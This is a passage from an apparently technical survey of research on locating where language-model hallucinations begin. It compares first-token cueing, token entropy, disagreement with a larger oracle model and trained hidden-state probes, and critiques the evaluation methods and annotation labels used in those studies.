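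The differences between layers are no larger than chance would produce. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, 24 independent trials per layer would give a standard deviation of 9.5 points between layers, close to the reported 9.1. At least one of the 28 layers would more likely than not reach 87.5%. If the true repair rate were also the same at every layer, at least one would more likely than not reach 33.3%. When Akarlar patched the best corruption layer again at the same step in another part of the study, the corruption rate was 58.3%. Repair rates for that layer and step range from 12.5% to 33.3%.

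Patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the number of repairs from 3 to 8 out of 24, which Akarlar takes as a sign that a false path resists correction. But corruptions also rose, from 14 to 18. The step-by-step tests covered only the first five steps of short completions, so they provide little evidence about a false detail several sentences into a biography.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports contrary evidence from experiments that cut off a model's reasoning partway and regenerate it from that point.

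*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* found that correct final answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. If false answers were hard to escape once a generation had committed to them, the wrong ones would reappear more often. However, reasoning towards an answer gives a model more chances to correct itself than completing a sentence does.

### Supplying the first token of the right answer

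A simpler way to test whether a false answer was avoidable is to change the token where it diverges from the correct one. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with 16 open models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions without a source document. The researchers then started each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They call this first-token cueing, after the way a first sound can help people find a word they know.

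On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong, and the cue corrected 46.7% of those errors. It also made 4.2% of the model's correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it in two Llama models.

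The cue also reveals part of the answer. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore checked which errors the models could also correct by reasoning step by step, with 16 attempts and no cue. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%.

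Combining the two tests gives a stricter estimate of knowledge that the models had stored but failed to retrieve. About 36% of the 8B model's errors and 29% of the 70B model's passed both. These shares may still include lucky guesses, since one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough.

Another control tests more directly whether the model recognizes the correct start or is guessing. The researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer and tested each question with its own cue and with its partner's. A question about an Olympic host, for example, might get the start of "Paris" and the start of "London". They compared cues to which the model had assigned similar probabilities. Either cue usually changed the answer, but the continuation had lower entropy after the correct cue in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about which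 start was right, though not much.

Llama 3.1 8B gained little from choosing among its own alternative answers. Sok and colleagues had it start an answer with each of 36 letters and digits, then pick the answer to which it gave the highest probability. Exact-match accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although the candidates included a correct answer for 64.2% of the questions. When the model's own first character was wrong, the model was usually still more confident in it than in the correct one.

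### When the first token is not enough

Even in the best case, cueing left about half of the errors uncorrected. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar limit when they edited the model's final hidden state. In a substantial fraction of errors, they could decode the correct first token from the middle layers even though the model output a different one. Strengthening the correct token's signal made most of the models studied output it in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Being able to decode the correct first token is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the whole answer.

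A model can also begin correctly and go wrong afterwards. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16–47% of the wrong answers, tokens that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. About four-fifths of this subset started with such a token and then diverged from the correct answer, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" may reflect knowledge of the economist, of the singer or just of a common name.

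How often the correct first token is already in place when the answer is wrong depends on the method. Sok and colleagues found it in place in only 7.4% of errors, but they counted one form of each answer, while Yeom and colleagues accepted the first token of any listed alias. Yeom and colleagues also graded by matching strings, which can mark a correct but differently worded answer as wrong.

Yeom and colleagues extended their measurements to 500 full-sentence answers by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probability of a correct start was close to zero except where the answer began, where it averaged 0.92 in correct responses and 0.77 in false ones. The sharp peak is partly a result of how the measure works, because a city's name is an unlikely next token until the sentence reaches a point where a city would fit. The high value in false responses is more informative, but it is ambiguous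 in the same way as "Adam".

### Branching in a biography

A branching experiment on a biography would need a separate outcome for each detail, because a biography has no single final answer. Resampling just before "Viklund" could show whether other versions name a different medal. Resampling from the start of the sentence would be harder to interpret, because many versions would never mention a prize. Branching also takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each GPT-3.5 answer they analysed.

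Sok and colleagues suggest that in long texts, the counterpart of their cue would be the first token of each factual claim. An experimenter could stop Torvald's biography after "died in", supply the start of "Gothenburg" and see whether the model completes it. Giving the same cue in biographies of invented Swedish chemists would show how often the model completes the name by guessing. If it did so just as often for them as for Torvald, its success with her would not be evidence that it had stored where she died.

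## Token-level uncertainty around an onset

Token entropy tends to rise when a model begins to confabulate, but for only about one token. If it rose at every onset, a detector could use it to mark onsets as the text appeared. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes its next-token probabilities, whereas branching experiments need many continuations at every position.

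### The first token of a span

The best evidence comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported words. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarised news articles.

Snel and Oh took the answers from the four open models in the corpus (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2). They recomputed each model's scores for every possible next token and derived entropy, the probability of the token it wrote, and several related signals. Then they grouped the unsupported tokens by position in the span and calculated an AUC for each position against supported tokens.

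For first tokens, entropy had an AUC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than chance. The same pattern appeared on average within single responses, but the first-token AUC varied widely between responses.

Torvald's invented prize shows why the signal fades. Suppose the model writes "Viklund Medal" as three tokens: "Vik", "lund" and "Medal". If it has stored no prize for Torvald, it might choose among eight equally likely first tokens, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. After "Vik", it might give "lund" a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits. The entropy falls because "Vik" makes "lund" easy to predict, even though the model has no more basis for the second token than for the first.

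Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, give a real case. They asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers without being an official language of the United States. The model began its wrong answer with "Spanish", to which it gave a low probability, and then finished the sentence with high ones. They write the chance that a token is right as

P(right) = P(right | previous right) × P(previous right) + P(right | previous wrong) × P(previous wrong)

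The model's probability for a token is conditional on the tokens before it and doesn't account for the chance that those tokens are wrong. Suppose "Viklund" has a 10% chance of being right, and "Medal" has a 98% chance if "Viklund" is right and none otherwise. "Medal" then has about a 10% chance of being right overall, although the model still gives it a probability of 98%.

Since most unsupported tokens are not the first in their span, entropy does poorly over a whole text. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that spans in RAGTruth average 9.4 words. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 on first tokens and 0.52 on the rest would have an overall AUC of

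(1/9.4) × 0.80 + (8.4/9.4) × 0.52 = 0.55

Itkin measured 0.551 for entropy over all tokens. The close match is partly luck, because that entropy came from TinyLlama, a small model that did not write the answers.

### Entropy also rises before correct details

Snel and Oh compared first tokens with all supported tokens, including word endings and articles, which are easy to predict. A fairer comparison would use the first tokens of supported names and dates. They checked that position in the response did not explain the pattern, but that check does not address the difference in token types.

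Yeom and colleagues measured token entropy in 500 full-sentence responses from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy peaked where the answer began, whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average, but the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The highest-entropy token in the sentence was the start of the answer in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%. The highest peak would therefore often mark something else, such as a choice of phrasing.

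In short answers, the first token remains informative even when the comparison is fair. Sok and colleagues compared the first tokens of right and wrong answers in 16 models and found AUCs between about 0.6 and 0.85. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy at the first token predicted correctness nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while the second and third tokens did much worse. *The First Token Knows* (2026) computes a confidence score from the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, rescaling their entropy so that 1 means complete certainty and 0 means an even spread. A program can find the start of a short answer by skipping spaces and labels such as "Answer:", but a biography has dozens of places where a fact begins, and nothing marks them in advance.

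Results on biographies are much weaker. Yeh and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compute entropies for biographies written by ChatGPT, then averaged them over each name or phrase. These averages detected unsupported items with an AUC of 0.57. At the best threshold, the method caught 86% of the unsupported items, but only 17% of the items it flagged were unsupported, barely above the 15% rate in the data. The result probably understates how well ChatGPT's own entropy would work, because averaging dilutes a peak at the first token and Llama was scoring another model's text.

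They also found that models were least confident in the first few words of a sentence, where errors are rarest. Only 9% of the first six words were unsupported, compared with 36% of the last six. Obeso and colleagues use token entropy as one baseline for their probes, but it is easy to beat in long text.

Even a detector with an AUC of 0.8 would produce mostly false alarms. By Itkin's count, 0.6% of supported words are followed by an unsupported one, so 1,000 supported words lead to about six onsets. If the scores for onsets and supported words follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of supported words would catch roughly half of those onsets, giving about three correct alarms and a hundred false ones.

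### What the RAGTruth labels test

RAGTruth tests faithfulness to the supplied documents, so Niu and colleagues deliberately count true statements as hallucinations when the documents do not mention them, such as a local officer's name. The model may have recalled that name from its training, in which case the span begins where the output stops relying on the documents, not where it stops relying on stored knowledge. Snel and Oh's result may therefore not apply to answers written from memory.

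An error can also start after the first token labelled as part of it. In one example from the corpus, a passage recommends 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The answer suggests an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Annotators marked that whole phrase, although the range matches the passage and the conflict begins only with the words "for the best pictures". Two annotators agreed on 78.8% of spans.

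Snel and Oh report that the first token also stands out in the second and later spans of a response. Their sample sizes for this result are unclear. They list 1,832 spans for Llama 2 7B, but RAGTruth contains 3,302 spans for that model, and 1,832 is the number of responses with at least one span.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

If entropy fades after one token, some other signal might last longer. Chakrabarti looks for one by comparing a model with a larger model, which the paper calls an oracle. Let *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) be the model's probability for a possible next token *x*, and *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*) the oracle's. Their disagreement about that token is

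δ(*x*) = ln *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) − ln *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*)

It is positive when the model rates the token higher than the oracle does. The average of δ over the tokens the model might write, E[δ], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The variance of any quantity is its mean square minus the square of its mean, so

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first term "squared bias" and the second "risk". Risk is high when the size of the disagreement varies greatly across candidate tokens.

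Suppose the biography has reached "died in" and only three cities are possible:

| Next token | Model | Oracle | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lund | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Stockholm | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The average disagreement is 0.50 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.92 − 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.167. The mean square is 0.355, which splits into a squared bias of 0.028 and a risk of 0.327.

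The model's own entropy appears inside the bias:

E[δ] = −Σ *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) ln *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*) − H(*p*<sub>M</sub>)

In the example this is 1.207 − 1.040 = 0.167 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms). If the oracle instead gave the same probabilities as the model, the entropy would still be 1.040 nats, but δ would be zero for every city and the risk would disappear. Entropy cannot be used to detect the risk, because no calculation that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

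Chakrabarti concludes that risk is invisible to the model, which goes further than the algebra supports. The same replacement also reduces the bias to zero, so entropy cannot reveal the bias either. Entropy may still rise and fall with risk in practice, even though it does not determine risk. The argument also covers only output probabilities. Two hidden states can give the same next-token probabilities and still differ in other ways that a probe could detect.

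The paper also reports that risk makes up a growing share of the mean square as models get larger, from 31% in Qwen3-1.7B to 49% in Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-32B as the oracle. Some growth is expected mathematically. When two sets of probabilities are close, the average disagreement is about half the variance, so halving the risk cuts the squared bias to a quarter. Risk's share will therefore tend to rise as a model comes closer to its oracle, whether or not its errors become harder to detect.

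### How quickly the signals decay

Chakrabarti measured entropy, bias and risk around the first unsupported claim in answers to LongFact++ prompts. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers without source documents, and Qwen3-14B served as the oracle. All three signals jumped at the onset and then decayed. Each signal's half-life is the number of tokens over which it loses half of its rise above the level where it settles. The last three columns give values in nats for Qwen3-8B, with risk as a standard deviation.

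| Signal | Half-life in tokens, four models | Before onset | At onset | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.2–0.9 | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Bias | 2.5–3.1 | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Risk | 3.4–4.6 | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

The entropy result agrees with Snel and Oh's and extends it to answers from memory. The changes in bias and risk also fade, but more slowly, halving roughly every three to five tokens. In Qwen3-8B, about a fifth of the rise in risk remains after ten tokens. Across the four models, risk settles 0% to 9% above its earlier level, and entropy settles 11% to 45% above its own. Risk is the better marker for the first few tokens after an onset, but these figures show no advantage for it later.

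The difference in half-lives also depends on the oracle. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from another family, the average half-life was 1.5 tokens for risk, 1.7 for bias and 0.4 for entropy. The two families tokenize text differently, and converting between their tokens adds noise, which may explain part of the change.

All these rises are relative to the five tokens before the onset. A supported claim may begin with a similar jump, as Yeom and colleagues found for entropy. Curves aligned to the first tokens of supported claims would show how much of the pattern is specific to errors.

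Chakrabarti also describes a "precarious" state, in which entropy and bias are low but risk is high. A single unlikely token can produce it. Suppose the model assigns three cities probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the oracle assigns them 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The entropy is only 0.39 nats and the squared bias 0.08, but the risk is 1.88. Both assign the same probability to the most likely city, but the model has a 5% chance of writing the third city, which is almost impossible under the oracle.

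If this state helps one error lead to another, it should be more common between two unsupported claims than between an unsupported claim and a supported one. In Qwen3-14B, 40% of tokens were in this state in the first case and 23% in the second. The difference was much smaller in the 8B model (44% against 38%) and the 4B model (38% against 36%), and slightly reversed in the 1.7B model. The evidence therefore comes mostly from one model and 178 pairs of claims.

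### Semantic entropy on consecutive errors

Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so it might still detect errors after token entropy has dropped. Chakrabarti calculated it for 13,758 unsupported claims from the same four Qwen3 models. For each claim, a separate language model judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy of that three-way split.

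Uncertainty scores were 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. In Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. A detector with one fixed threshold would therefore tend to catch the first unsupported claim in a run and miss more of those that follow.

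Chakrabarti takes the drop as a sign that the model has become confident in a false line of text, but it could instead reflect how specific the later claims are. The other 25 answers start from the prompt, not from the first false claim. Suppose Torvald's biography goes on to name the society that awards the Viklund Medal. Few of the other answers will mention the medal, so nearly all of them will neither support nor contradict the claim. If all 25 do neither, the entropy is zero, as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. A split of 24 to 1 gives 0.168 nats, about the average for later claims in Qwen3-8B. Sampling new continuations from just after the first false claim would test the confidence explanation more directly.

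The published averages cover only unsupported claims, so they do not give the method's accuracy. The method could still separate supported from unsupported claims if supported claims late in an answer also have lower scores.

### Reducing the risk during generation

To test whether risk causes errors, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model and changed the model's probabilities as it wrote. The program stepped in when the model gave the oracle's preferred token unusually little probability. For two tokens at a time, it then replaced the model's probabilities with

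*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) exp[−λ(δ(*x*) − μ)² + νδ(*x*)]

Here μ is the average disagreement before the change. The λ term lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from μ. The program sets λ to reduce the variance to a fixed fraction of its original value, and ν to keep the average at μ.

Halving the risk in the three-city example raises Gothenburg's probability from 0.50 to 0.76 and lowers Lund's from 0.25 to 0.10 and Stockholm's from 0.25 to 0.14. The method shifts probability toward tokens on which the disagreement is close to average. It does not simply copy the oracle, since Stockholm loses probability even though it is the oracle's most probable token.

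In six models from three families, the best setting cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in Qwen3-14B and from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B. Answers stayed the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the drop was not just a result of the models producing less content.

Any change to the probabilities can change the text that follows, which could remove some errors by chance. Some of Chakrabarti's settings serve as a control for this because they increased the variance instead of reducing it. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, those settings had almost no effect or made the answers worse. The two Llama models lack this control because the program reduced the variance where it was meant to increase it.

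The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only 17 to 23 starting answers per model. The intervention also changes more than the risk. In the three-city example, the divergence of the new probabilities from the oracle's rises from 0.17 to 0.31 nats, because the fixed average still uses the original *p*<sub>M</sub>. The entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.72 nats, so the model samples unlikely tokens less often. That alone might prevent many errors, without any oracle. The experiment does not include a comparison that makes the model's probabilities equally concentrated without using the oracle's.

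In a second test, Chakrabarti applied the change only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, and reports that this prevented 21–60% of the second errors. Chance could explain much of this result. Chakrabarti selected cases in which the next claim was unsupported in the original answer, so the error rate without the intervention was 100% by construction. But in Chakrabarti's own counts for mixed answers, an unsupported claim is followed by another only 50% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 60% of the time in Qwen3-4B. Resampling the next claim could by itself avoid about 50% of the errors in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Qwen3-4B. The intervention avoided 33–39% and 50–52%, respectively. The selected prompts may be harder than average, so measuring any extra benefit would require a control that only resampled the next claim.

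### How much of the effect comes from the oracle

The stronger model determines both when the intervention acts and which tokens lose probability. These stronger models, or oracles, were Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, each larger than the models it corrected. Chakrabarti therefore calls the result an upper limit on what a controller could achieve, not a usable way to generate text.

In experiments by Sok and colleagues, supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token was already the model's second to fifth choice. Chakrabarti's program intervenes where the oracle gives a token a higher probability than the smaller model does, and it can promote a token that was already among the smaller model's leading choices. Fewer errors could therefore mean that the oracle supplied missing knowledge, rather than that the smaller model had the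 knowledge but sampled badly.

The oracle's knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole effect. With the intervention, 8.8% of Qwen3-14B's claims were unsupported, while the oracle, Qwen3-32B, averages about 25% on the full set of LongFact++ prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but Qwen3-14B would be unlikely to do so much better than the oracle if it gained only the oracle's knowledge. Agreement between two models may also be a good sign that a token is correct, and sampling fewer unlikely tokens probably helps. Repeating the experiment with an oracle that has stored no more facts than Qwen3-14B would help separate these explanations.

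The oracle also suggests that an error begins before its labelled onset. Bias peaked sharply where the program intervened, typically several tokens before the labelled onset. The peak is sharp partly because the program intervenes only when the disagreement is unusually large. If the lag is real, a detector that waits for the first labelled token is already late, which matters for any measure of detection delay.

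### The extent and end of a span

One way to find the rest of a span is to carry forward the uncertainty at its start. Yeh and colleagues tested a method called Focus, which adds to each token's score a weighted average of earlier tokens' scores, with the most weight on the tokens the model attends to most. The score for "Medal" would then include some of the uncertainty at "Viklund". The AUC on ChatGPT's biographies rose from 0.57 to 0.78. Part of the gain may come from Focus also ignoring every word that is not a name or other keyword.

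Carrying uncertainty forward also causes errors. Focus missed fewer unsupported items late in a sentence but wrongly flagged more supported ones there. Tokens in a true detail can attend to a false detail even when the true one doesn't depend on it, and the method has no separate signal for where the false content ends.

Itkin's detector learns from labelled examples how far to extend a span. It combines 33 measurements per word, including overlap with the source document, whether the document implies the sentence, and TinyLlama's uncertainty. On RAGTruth, a classifier that classified each word separately had an AUC of 0.730, while a recurrent network that processed the whole answer in both directions had an AUC of 0.840. The network's AUC fell to 0.791 when Itkin shuffled the words. Word order helps because an unsupported word is followed by another unsupported word 90% of the time.

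Uncertainty contributes little to that result. In a single run, the network reached 0.832 using only features of the text, such as overlap with the document, and 0.845 with all 33 measurements. It also had difficulty finding boundaries, even though it could read the words after each onset, which a detector working during generation cannot do. Only 17% of the onsets it reported were within three words of a real one, and it found 30% of the real ones.

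The end of a span is even harder to detect, because token entropy can be low on both sides of it. In "Viklund Medal for her work on resins", the text returns to supported content after "Medal", but "for" is easy to predict there. Snel and Oh suggest studying the last token of each span but did not test this. Entropy can locate some onsets, mainly those where the model was choosing among several candidates. It will miss a confident error such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, and it cannot show where a span ends.

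## Probes that score every token

Token entropy drops almost as soon as an unsupported span begins. A trained probe can use the whole hidden state instead of only the next-token probabilities. In long answers, probes detect invented names, dates and citations far more reliably than entropy does, although the usual tests don't show whether a probe finds the token where an invention starts.

### Labelling the entities

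Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five open models that answered without a source document. To get answers full of checkable details, they used LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and built LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. Most of the new prompts are questions on narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others ask for biographies, research overviews with references, or the background of landmark US court cases. A standard ending asks for as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible, which probably leads models to invent more than they would in response to everyday questions.

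Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. An entity had to be right in its sentence as well as real, so "Lund" as Torvald's place of death and "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace would both count as hallucinated. The overall results don't show how well the probes detect errors like the Obama one, in which the model recalls the wrong association.

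The median span was five tokens long, and about a tenth had 13 or more. Long spans often cover errors that lie in a whole claim rather than in a single name. For example, the National Academy of Sciences exists, but the claim that someone was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may still be false.

### Training on the most telling token

The basic probe is linear. It reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers and gives each token a score *pᵢ* between 0 and 1. The simplest way to train it would be to give every token in a span the span's label and penalise each wrong score. If *y* is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, the usual penalty for one token is the binary cross-entropy:

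BCE(*y*, *p*) = −ln *p* if *y* = 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) if *y* = 0

Penalizing the probe for a low score on any token in a wrong span works badly when only part of the span is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The high score on "02" correctly marks the error, but the four penalties still add up to 5.9, nearly all of it from the first three tokens. Raising their scores would be a mistake, because "born in 20" could also lead to the right year.

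Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-max term, which looks only at the highest score in each span:

*L* = (1 − ω) Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* BCE(*yᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + ω Σ*ₛ* BCE(*yₛ*, max *pᵢ* in *s*)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over spans. The weight *wᵢ* is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, since most tokens fall outside spans. In the example, the span-max penalty is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. A supported span gets a low penalty only if all its tokens score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each span.

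That schedule makes the probe a poor marker of where a false span begins. Once ω reaches 1, the loss no longer rewards a high score on the span's first token, where entropy is most informative, so the probe's score can stay low until the last token. The loss also no longer penalises high scores outside the spans.

A second version of the probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA) to the model. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices, so training can alter the model with relatively few new parameters. Because the adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads, the basic linear probe is better evidence of what the original model contained.

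The adapters can also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained without any limit on such changes lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty on changes to the next-token probabilities brought accuracy back up to 71.2% and only slightly reduced detection AUC, from 0.894 to 0.890.

### How well the probes do

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions that Obeso and colleagues kept out of training, and TriviaQA contains short trivia questions.

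| Method | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall at 10% false positives | HealthBench AUC | TriviaQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes outperform the other methods by a wide margin on long answers, including medical ones unlike their training data. The TriviaQA figures are probably too high for every method, because the test included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

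With a recall of 72%, the probe with adapters still makes many errors. If 20 of every 100 entities are fabricated, it catches about 14 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5 and replacing it with a statement that the model doesn't know. Based on their percentages, on 1,000 short factual questions this would cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from about 549 to 95, but also its correct answers from about 212 to 96.

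Probes detect hallucinations much better than asking the model directly. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a long answer back to the model and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68. Fine-tuning the models on this task helped only slightly. The hidden states therefore contain information about errors that is not readily available from the models' answers.

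More complex probes may not add much. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small multi-layer network and trained it on the same kind of labels for Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. They also report that AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but their AUC and accuracy figures match to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset. Those are different measures, so one set is probably a mistake. Recall improved much more on trivia answers written by a different model, from 17% to 69%.

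### What a high AUC can hide

Obeso and colleagues give the scoring program the boundaries of each entity, then score the entity by its highest-scoring token. Suppose the probe gives "Viklund" 0.2 and "Medal" 0.9. The whole entity scores 0.9, just as it would if the probe had given 0.9 to the first token. High scores on "won the" or "for her work" would not lower the AUC, because those words lie outside any entity. An AUC of 0.90 therefore shows that the probe classifies entities well when it is given their boundaries, but doesn't establish that it found the onset of confabulation.

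The AUC also pools entities from a thousand answers, so a probe can get much of it by recognising difficult topics. Suppose half the answers cover easy topics, with 10% of entities fabricated, and half cover hard ones, with 50% fabricated. A detector that gave every entity in an answer the same score, low for easy topics and high for hard ones, would have an AUC of 0.74 but could not mark a transition within an answer. Calculating the AUC separately for each answer and then averaging would remove this advantage.

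Another possible shortcut is length. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, even if the scores are random. For spans of *n* and *m* tokens, the chance that the first has the higher maximum is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

If fabricated spans were eight tokens long and supported ones four, random scores would give an AUC of 0.67. Fabricated spans may well be longer, since the annotator marked whole phrases when it could not trace an error to one name. But longer fabricated spans would also raise the AUC of token entropy in these tests, so length alone cannot explain why the probes do so much better than entropy.

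The effect could be larger in a test on mathematics problems, where Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score. The linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.86, which they take as a sign that it detects errors in general as well as invented entities. But if wrong solutions tend to be longer, they give the probe more chances to produce a high score. Comparing right and wrong solutions of equal length would show whether the probe still separates them.

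Answer length is a problem for detectors that score whole answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several on short factual questions and found that token count alone detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73. For Mistral 7B, length averaged 0.69, compared with 0.64 for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words in its answer. Eigenscore, a detector that compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with length.

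Part of this could come from the labels, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. The detectors it tests are also not trained on labelled examples and do not score individual tokens. Length is therefore a possible shortcut that needs to be ruled out for token probes in long answers, but no one has shown that these probes rely on it. The closest equivalent to length for them is a token's position in the answer, which would give an AUC of only about 0.59 by the estimate for Qwen3-32B.

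The probes seem to have learned more than which types of entity are wrong most often. A probe that had learned only that, say, dates are wrong more often than places could not tell a correct date from an incorrect one. Obeso and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each type of entity in answers by Llama 3.1 8B and found broadly similar results across types.

### How many of the flagged entities are fabricated?

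A probe learns from its labels, and these labels, which came from Claude, contain many errors. Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 spans independently, who agreed with Claude on 84% of them. For a stricter test, they reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 false details in 100 texts. Claude flagged 729 of these (80.6%), but also 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The false positives matter most when fabrications are rare. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 entities are fabricated:

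| | Entities | Flagged by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 200 | 161 |
| Real | 800 | 126 |

Of the 287 flagged entities, only 161 (56%) are fabricated. The true share may be slightly higher. The planted errors Claude missed were ones it never identified as entities, and it correctly labelled every planted error it did identify. If it also skipped real entities at the same rate, 61% of the flagged ones would be fabricated.

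At that rate, even a perfect detector of fabrication would do badly on the test. It would rank the fabricated 61% of flagged entities above every unflagged one, but could only guess between the other 39% and the unflagged ones, since all of those are real. Its AUC would be

0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.81

The linear probe scored 0.87 and the probe with adapters scored 0.90. If a higher share of entities were fabricated, the limit would rise, to 0.87 at 30% and 0.90 at 40%, but the probes would still need to be nearly perfect to reach it.

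One possible explanation is that the annotator makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the doctored passages. The average passage had nine planted errors, and changing an event could make the unchanged date beside it wrong, in which case Claude would have been right to flag that date. However, Obeso and colleagues expect Wikipedia facts to be easier to verify than most of what models write.

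The probes may also have learned to predict the annotator's mistakes. Claude was instructed to mark obscure claims as unverifiable unless it could confirm them, and the dataset counts claims marked unverifiable as hallucinated. A probe that detects obscure facts would match these labels even when the facts are true. Evaluating the probes against labels from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, raised the AUC by about 0.01, but two related models with the same instructions may well make the same mistakes.

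In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire separated unverifiable claims from unsupported ones. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer LongFact++ prompts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check nearly five million entities. Gemini classified 22.9% as unsupported and could not determine whether another 11.6% were supported. Merging the two groups, as Obeso and colleagues did, would have made the unverifiable claims a third of the "hallucinated" entities.

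### Probes on other models' text

Obeso and colleagues also tested each of the five probes with adapters on answers written by the other four models. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on answers from the probe's own model. The main results also come from probes trained on answers from more than one model. Based on the reported sample sizes, about 64% of the answers used to train the probes for Llama 3.3 70B came from other models.

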